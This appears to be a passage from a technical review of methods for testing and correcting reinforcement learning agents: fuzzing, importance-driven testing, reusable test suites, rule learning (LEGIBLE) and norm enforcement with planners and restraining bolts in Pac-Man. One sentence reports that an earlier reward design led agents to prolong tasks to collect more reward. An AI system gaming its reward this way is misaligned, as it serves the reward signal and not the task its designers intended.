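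Researchers have since proposed many other ways to fuzz RL agents. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Kang, You and colleagues, July 2026) compared five of them with random testing. Each had 12 hours to find crashes in three simulated tasks: driving a weak car up a hill, walking on two legs and driving through a city. MDPFuzz, a fast method, found the most distinct crashes in every task, though many of them were alike. Random testing came second in the two simpler tasks. For the walking robot, it found about 8,000 crashes, compared with 11,900 for MDPFuzz and 97 for the weakest method. It came fourth in city driving, which suggests that guiding the search matters more in complex environments. The methods found crashes from almost entirely different starting conditions, so Kang and colleagues recommend combining them.

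Kang and colleagues left Tappler's 2022 method out of the comparison. They list it among methods excluded because the code was not public or the results were hard to replicate, without saying which reason applied. The 2022 paper states that its technical appendix includes the source code. Kang and colleagues also decided against the 2024 repair method, which they considered too complex and too specific to transfer to their experiments. A direct comparison would be awkward in any case, since the five methods mainly vary the starting conditions, while Tappler's fuzzing varies the sequence of actions.

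Some of the findings are still relevant to Tappler's work. The Mario study did not compare its boundary tests with tests from randomly chosen states, which is a serious gap because random testing performed well. Kang and colleagues also retrained the walking robot on the crashes that each method had found, and they too saw side effects. In the best case, the method that had supplied the crashes found 41.5% fewer of them after retraining. But when the robot was retrained on crashes from another method, CureFuzz, random testing found 48% more crashes than before.

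## Choosing the decisions to test, and correcting agents with rules

*Test Where Decisions Matter* (2024) ranks every state in a model of the environment by how much the agent's decision there affects safety, whereas the Mario tests followed a single route. Tappler wrote the paper with Könighofer, her TU Graz colleague Stefan Pranger, and Hana Chockler of King's College London. Chockler had earlier helped develop a statistical ranking based on what happened when researchers slightly changed a policy's decisions.

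### Importance-driven testing

The method needs an MDP of the environment and a safety rule, and it works for agents that always pick the same action in the same state. For every state, a program computes two estimates of the agent's probability of staying safe. The optimistic estimate assumes that the agent makes the safest choice in every state where the program has not yet tested it, and the pessimistic estimate assumes the most dangerous choice. According to the model, the agent's real probability lies between the two.

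The ranking uses the same value as a shield does: val(*s*, *a*), the highest possible probability of staying safe after action *a* in state *s*. The importance of a state is the difference between its best and worst actions:

rank(*s*) = max val(*s*, *a*) − min val(*s*, *a*).

Suppose a robot stands at the edge of a pit, where its best action has a value of 0.99 and its worst has a value of 0.40. In a corridor further back, the best action also has a value of 0.99, but the worst has 0.97. The ranks are 0.59 and 0.02, so the program tests the decision at the pit first. Even the worst action in the corridor is unlikely to hurt the robot if it acts safely afterwards.

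To test a decision, the program queries the policy for its action in that state and deletes the other actions there from the model. If the robot picks the action with a value of 0.40, the optimistic estimate for the state at the pit drops from 0.99 to 0.40. Decisions that lead towards the pit now matter more, so they move up the ranking for the next round. The known unsafe region thus grows outwards from the hazard. If the robot picks the safe action, the deletion removes the dangerous alternative, and the pessimistic estimate cannot fall.

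Testing stops when the two estimates are close enough in every state. If the tester requires a 95% probability of staying safe, a state passes once its pessimistic estimate reaches 0.95 and fails once its optimistic estimate falls below 0.95. A state can therefore pass without being tested when the agent would be safe enough even if it made the worst choices in all the untested states.

The first experiment used a small gridworld with lava and slippery tiles. It had 196 states, counting the directions the agent could face. One agent had started every training episode from the same place. The program had to test only 33 of this agent's decisions to classify 145 states as safe and the other 51 as unsafe. When the program picked decisions at random, it had to test almost every state. A second agent had started its training episodes from random places, and one round of tests proved it safe wherever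 safety was possible.

Pranger and colleagues then tested five drone controllers, each built for a different level of wind disturbance, in a model with 25,517 states. Other researchers had designed these controllers to be safe. The three for the weaker disturbances passed. The other two behaved unsafely in 15 and 775 states where safe behaviour was possible. For one of the controllers, the ranking cut the total time from about 30 minutes to four and a half.

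These proofs hold only for the given model. If the model understates how often the drone drifts in the wind, the controller can pass and still hit a building. A learned MDP would carry the same risk, since it can miss a real failure, as happened with the coin protocol. Pranger and colleagues plan to learn the MDP while the agent trains, which would make the method more widely usable but weaken its guarantee. The ranking also does not account for how often an agent reaches a state, so a high rank does not mean the danger is likely in ordinary use.

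For larger problems, the method groups similar important states into clusters and tests a sample from each. It marks the whole cluster as unsafe if any sampled state fails, and as safe if they all pass. The researchers tried this on an agent that plays the Atari game *Skiing*, in a model with about 2.2 million states, and tested 20% of each cluster. With an average of 25 states per cluster, the number of tests fell by a factor of up to five, and the total time fell from 127 minutes to 86. Larger clusters saved less because each failure marked more states as unsafe, which led to more tests around them.

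Clustering removes the guarantee, because an unsafe decision among the untested 80% can go unnoticed, especially if the states in a cluster are less alike than they appear. Testing can also mark the agent as failing in states where it would have behaved safely.

### Tests for more than one agent

In *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning*, Betten, Mazouni and colleagues (2025) object that most methods produce tests for only one agent. Developers usually train many agents with different settings, and producing a new test suite for each takes a lot of computing. Some tests may also be impossible for any agent to pass, and developers learn nothing about an agent when it fails one of these.

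Their remedy is to run each candidate test on a group of trained agents. They discard tests that every agent fails, prefer those that most agents fail, and keep only the hardest test of each kind to preserve variety. In four simplified Atari games, they used 15 agents to select tests and 20 others to evaluate them. Tests that a fuzzing method had produced against a single agent made the other agents fail between 24% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. Using the group to select tests raised these rates by roughly 5 to 17 percentage points. In *Space Invaders*, the group could confirm only 38% of the single-agent tests as passable.

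The objection applies only partly to Tappler's methods. The Mario safety tests were not made for any one agent. In importance-driven testing, the first ranking depends only on the model, so testers could reuse it for any agent in that environment. The later rounds follow one agent's decisions, so testers would have to repeat them for another agent. The model has one advantage over a group of agents, since it shows directly which states offer no safe way out. Betten and colleagues need one of their agents to pass a test before they can confirm that it is passable.

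### Learning rules from an agent

Importance-driven testing shows where an agent goes wrong but does not correct it. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, 2025) presents LEGIBLE, a method that does both. It looks for sensible decisions that the agent makes in some situations but not in similar ones.

LEGIBLE first records 600 episodes of the agent's behaviour. A technique called LIME changes details of a situation to see which ones influence the agent's choice. A rule-learning algorithm then searches for short rules that describe the choices, favouring the details that LIME found important. The rules describe actions the agent takes (positive rules) or avoids (negative rules). LEGIBLE keeps only rules that are at least 90% accurate and apply in at least 1% of cases.

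One rule from a Pac-Man agent was not to go north if there is a wall to the north and no food in that direction. The rule is sound because walking into a wall wastes a turn and loses a point. It should also hold for the other three directions, but the agent had not fully learned that. On the original map, LEGIBLE found a comparable rule for another direction that had six conditions instead of two, so it covered far fewer situations.

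To extend the rule, LEGIBLE uses metamorphic relations, which state how a decision should change when the situation changes. The idea comes from software testing, where it helps when nobody can fully define the correct output. For example, it is hard to define what a cat looks like, but a rotated picture of a cat should still count as a cat. In Pac-Man, the relation is a quarter turn. If the wall and the food move from north to east, so does the forbidden action. Three such turns give one rule for each direction.

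LEGIBLE then runs the agent under these rules. If exactly one positive rule applies, the agent must take the action that rule prescribes. Otherwise, the agent takes the action it rates highest among those that no negative rule forbids. If the agent earns significantly more reward with a set of rules than without it, LEGIBLE reports a weakness. The original rule and the relation help explain the weakness, which a failed test alone would not do.

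The experiments covered six Pac-Man levels and five driving tasks, with five trained agents in each. In the table, "random rules" are rules of similar form that the researchers generated without metamorphic relations. The final column gives the reward of agents that trained for twice as long without rules.

| Environment | Rule sets exposing a weakness | Same, random rules | Original reward | Reward with rules | Reward after longer training |
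|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man, small | 13% | 1% | 1,023.6 | 1,268.9 | 1,018.4 |
| Small, no capsules | 11% | 3% | 450.6 | 635.7 | 447.9 |
| Pac-Man, medium | 8% | 4% | 1,339.6 | 1,601.1 | 1,371.4 |
| Medium, no capsules | 9% | 0% | 840.9 | 1,050.2 | 789.4 |
| Pac-Man, original | 16% | 0% | 1,590.5 | 2,013.6 | 1,552.4 |
| Original, no capsules | 14% | 3% | 784.8 | 1,194.8 | 796.4 |
| Highway | 5% | 14% | 41.7 | 110.4 | 68.9 |
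| Highway, fast version | 12% | 20% | 48.1 | 193.8 | 74.3 |
| Merging | 16% | 24% | 23.8 | 28.7 | 25.6 |
| Intersection | 12% | 0% | 11.5 | 12.7 | 11.7 |
| Roundabout | 11% | 6% | 361.0 | 777.2 | 499.0 |

For the tests of reward with rules, a program combined several of the rule sets that had helped individually. The combined rules improved the average reward in every environment, though only slightly at the intersection, and always by more than longer training did. In Pac-Man, longer training brought almost no improvement.

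The evidence that the relations themselves help is weaker for driving. Random rules exposed more weaknesses than the relations did in three of the five tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit those tasks well, or that the agents had other faults that random rules happened to catch. The 5% in the highway task could also be due to chance, because the statistical test allows a false alarm rate of up to 5%.

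Users must write the relations by hand. For driving, the researchers assumed that a rule about one nearby vehicle also holds for the others, and that a rule for moving to the left lane can be mirrored for the right. The mirrored rule would be wrong on a road where drivers may overtake on only one side. Users must also divide numerical readings, such as distances, into intervals. The agent must choose from a fixed list of actions, and LEGIBLE requires the agent's rating of each one, so the method is not purely black-box. LEGIBLE also measures success by reward, which reflects safety only as far as it penalises accidents.

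Lopez-Miguel, Tappler and Bartocci (2026) reported in a talk dated 30 March, *Testing and Improving RL Policies via Rule Learning*, that about 15% of the learned rules exposed weaknesses in Pac-Man. This is near the top of the range in the table, where the six levels average 12%. They also reported that returns rose about fourfold in a highway environment, which matches the result for the fast version. Their next steps include handling continuous actions, such as turning a steering wheel by any angle, and building rules into the neural network.

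### Teaching norms to an agent

AIhub's *IJCAI2025 distinguished paper combining MORL with restraining bolts to learn normative behaviour* (2025) points out that agents working closely with people need to follow social, legal and ethical norms as well as safety rules. Some norms may appear only after training. In *ASP-Driven Emergency Planning for Norm Violations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Adam and Eiter give the example of a car that obeys every traffic law but overtakes cyclists at an unsettling speed. Retraining would take time, so they developed a planner that corrects the car's decisions in the meantime.

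They write the norms in answer set programming, a language in which a programmer states rules and a solver searches for solutions that satisfy them. One of their examples is a board game in which an agent heads for a target and kills any plant or frog it steps on. To add the norm "do not kill", the programmer writes a rule that imposes a penalty whenever the agent enters an occupied cell. The solver then searches for the plan with the lowest penalty over the next few moves, and if several plans tie, it chooses the moves the trained agent rates highest. Because frogs move unpredictably, it checks each plan against every way they could move.

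In *OFTEN-DEEPRL*, Lopez-Miguel, Adam and colleagues (2025) teach the neural network such corrections. Tappler and Eiter are among the co-authors, and the subject matches TAIGER's full title, "Training and Guiding AI Agents with Ethical Rules". According to Lopez-Miguel's abstract for the March talk, the method trains the agent partly on demonstrations, as the 2024 work with fuzz traces did. Here the demonstrations apparently come from the planner.

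The researchers tested it in Pac-Man, where eating a power pellet lets Pac-Man eat ghosts for extra points. The "vegan" norm forbids eating any ghost, and the "vegetarian" norm permits eating the blue one but not the orange one. With the planner alone, the agent broke the vegan norm an average of 0.19 times per game. With OFTEN-DEEPRL, this fell to 0.06, and the agent scored slightly more. Under the vegetarian norm, violations fell from 0.05 to 0.03 per game, and the share of games won rose from 74% to 88%.

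In this setting, whoever writes the logic program decides what counts as an ethical norm and how heavily to penalize breaking it. The agent learns to comply, but the method doesn't check whether the norm is a good one. The Pac-Man norms are stand-ins used to compare methods, since eating a ghost harms nobody.

### Norms that conflict

In *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler (2026) point out two limits of OFTEN-DEEPRL. A person has to write an abstract model of the environment for the planner, and the method handles only norms that apply continuously, such as "never eat a ghost", not norms such as "eat a ghost before you reach 100 points". In Lisbon in July 2026, they presented an alternative based on normative restraining bolts, which Neufeld had developed with other colleagues.

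A restraining bolt uses temporal logic to describe each way of breaking a norm and turns the description into a small automaton. The automaton tracks what matters for the norm during the game, such as whether Pac-Man has eaten a ghost yet. The agent sees the automaton's state along with the game. Whenever the automaton detects a violation of norm *i*, the program subtracts a penalty *rᵢ* from the agent's reward. An earlier version rewarded compliance instead, which gave agents a reason to prolong the task and collect more rewards.

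The researchers trained agents with two standard algorithms, DQN and PPO, and compared them with the published results for the planner and OFTEN-DEEPRL.

| Norm | Method | Games won | Average score | Violations per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Planner | 88% | 793 | 0.19 |
| Vegan | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 89% | 825 | 0.06 |
| Vegan | Restraining bolt, DQN | 93% | 869 | 0.009 |
| Vegan | Restraining bolt, PPO | 89% | 839 | 0.005 |
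| Vegetarian | Planner | 74% | 900 | 0.05 |
| Vegetarian | OFTEN-DEEPRL | 88% | 1,139 | 0.03 |
| Vegetarian | Restraining bolt, DQN | 90% | 1,214 | 0.053 |
| Vegetarian | Restraining bolt, PPO | 88% | 963 | 0.024 |

Without any norms, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game and scored about 1,490 points. Restraining bolts clearly did best on the vegan norm. On the vegetarian norm, OFTEN-DEEPRL was competitive. DQN scored more but broke the norm more often, while PPO broke it slightly less often but scored much less. PPO apparently had trouble distinguishing the two ghosts, and it seldom ate the blue one, which the norm allowed. Restraining bolts needed more training data, although each training step was faster because no planner had to run.

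The size of the penalties matters most when norms conflict. Strict priorities can lead to absurd results. If avoiding collisions always comes first, a self-driving car should never leave the garage, since every journey carries some risk. Neufeld and colleagues therefore allow a small loss on an important norm in return for a large gain on a lesser one. They score each trained policy by

(average score ÷ maximum score) + Σ *b*^*w*(*i*) · *cᵢ*,

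where *cᵢ* measures compliance with norm *i* and equals 1 if the agent never breaks it, *w*(*i*) is the norm's rank, and a higher rank means higher priority. With *b* = 10, each step up in rank makes a norm count ten times as much. A search then tries 100 combinations of penalties and keeps the one with the best score. This avoids an exact calculation that had needed up to 256 GB of memory for two norms in a much smaller environment, but it is still expensive. Each combination requires five trained agents, and the longest training runs take about five hours per agent on one processor core, or roughly 2,500 hours in total.

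In the hardest comparison, the vegan norm conflicted with a higher-priority duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. The PPO agents missed this deadline in 3.6% of games, compared with 41% for the DQN agents, which won only 18% of their games. The PPO agents ate 1.03 ghosts per game on average, close to the one required. When the researchers added a third norm, which required Pac-Man to sit out a turn after eating a ghost, the PPO agents almost always obeyed it.

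Agents that learned from screen images could follow the vegan norm, the vegetarian norm or the deadline separately. Training failed when the deadline conflicted with the vegan norm, because the penalty for missing the deadline came too long after the decisions that made the agent miss it. Even when agents learned from images, the program received correct information about events such as "Pac-Man has eaten the blue ghost" directly from the game. A robot or a car would have to recognise such events from its sensors, and any mistake could lead to an agent being punished when it had done nothing wrong, or to a real violation going unpunished.
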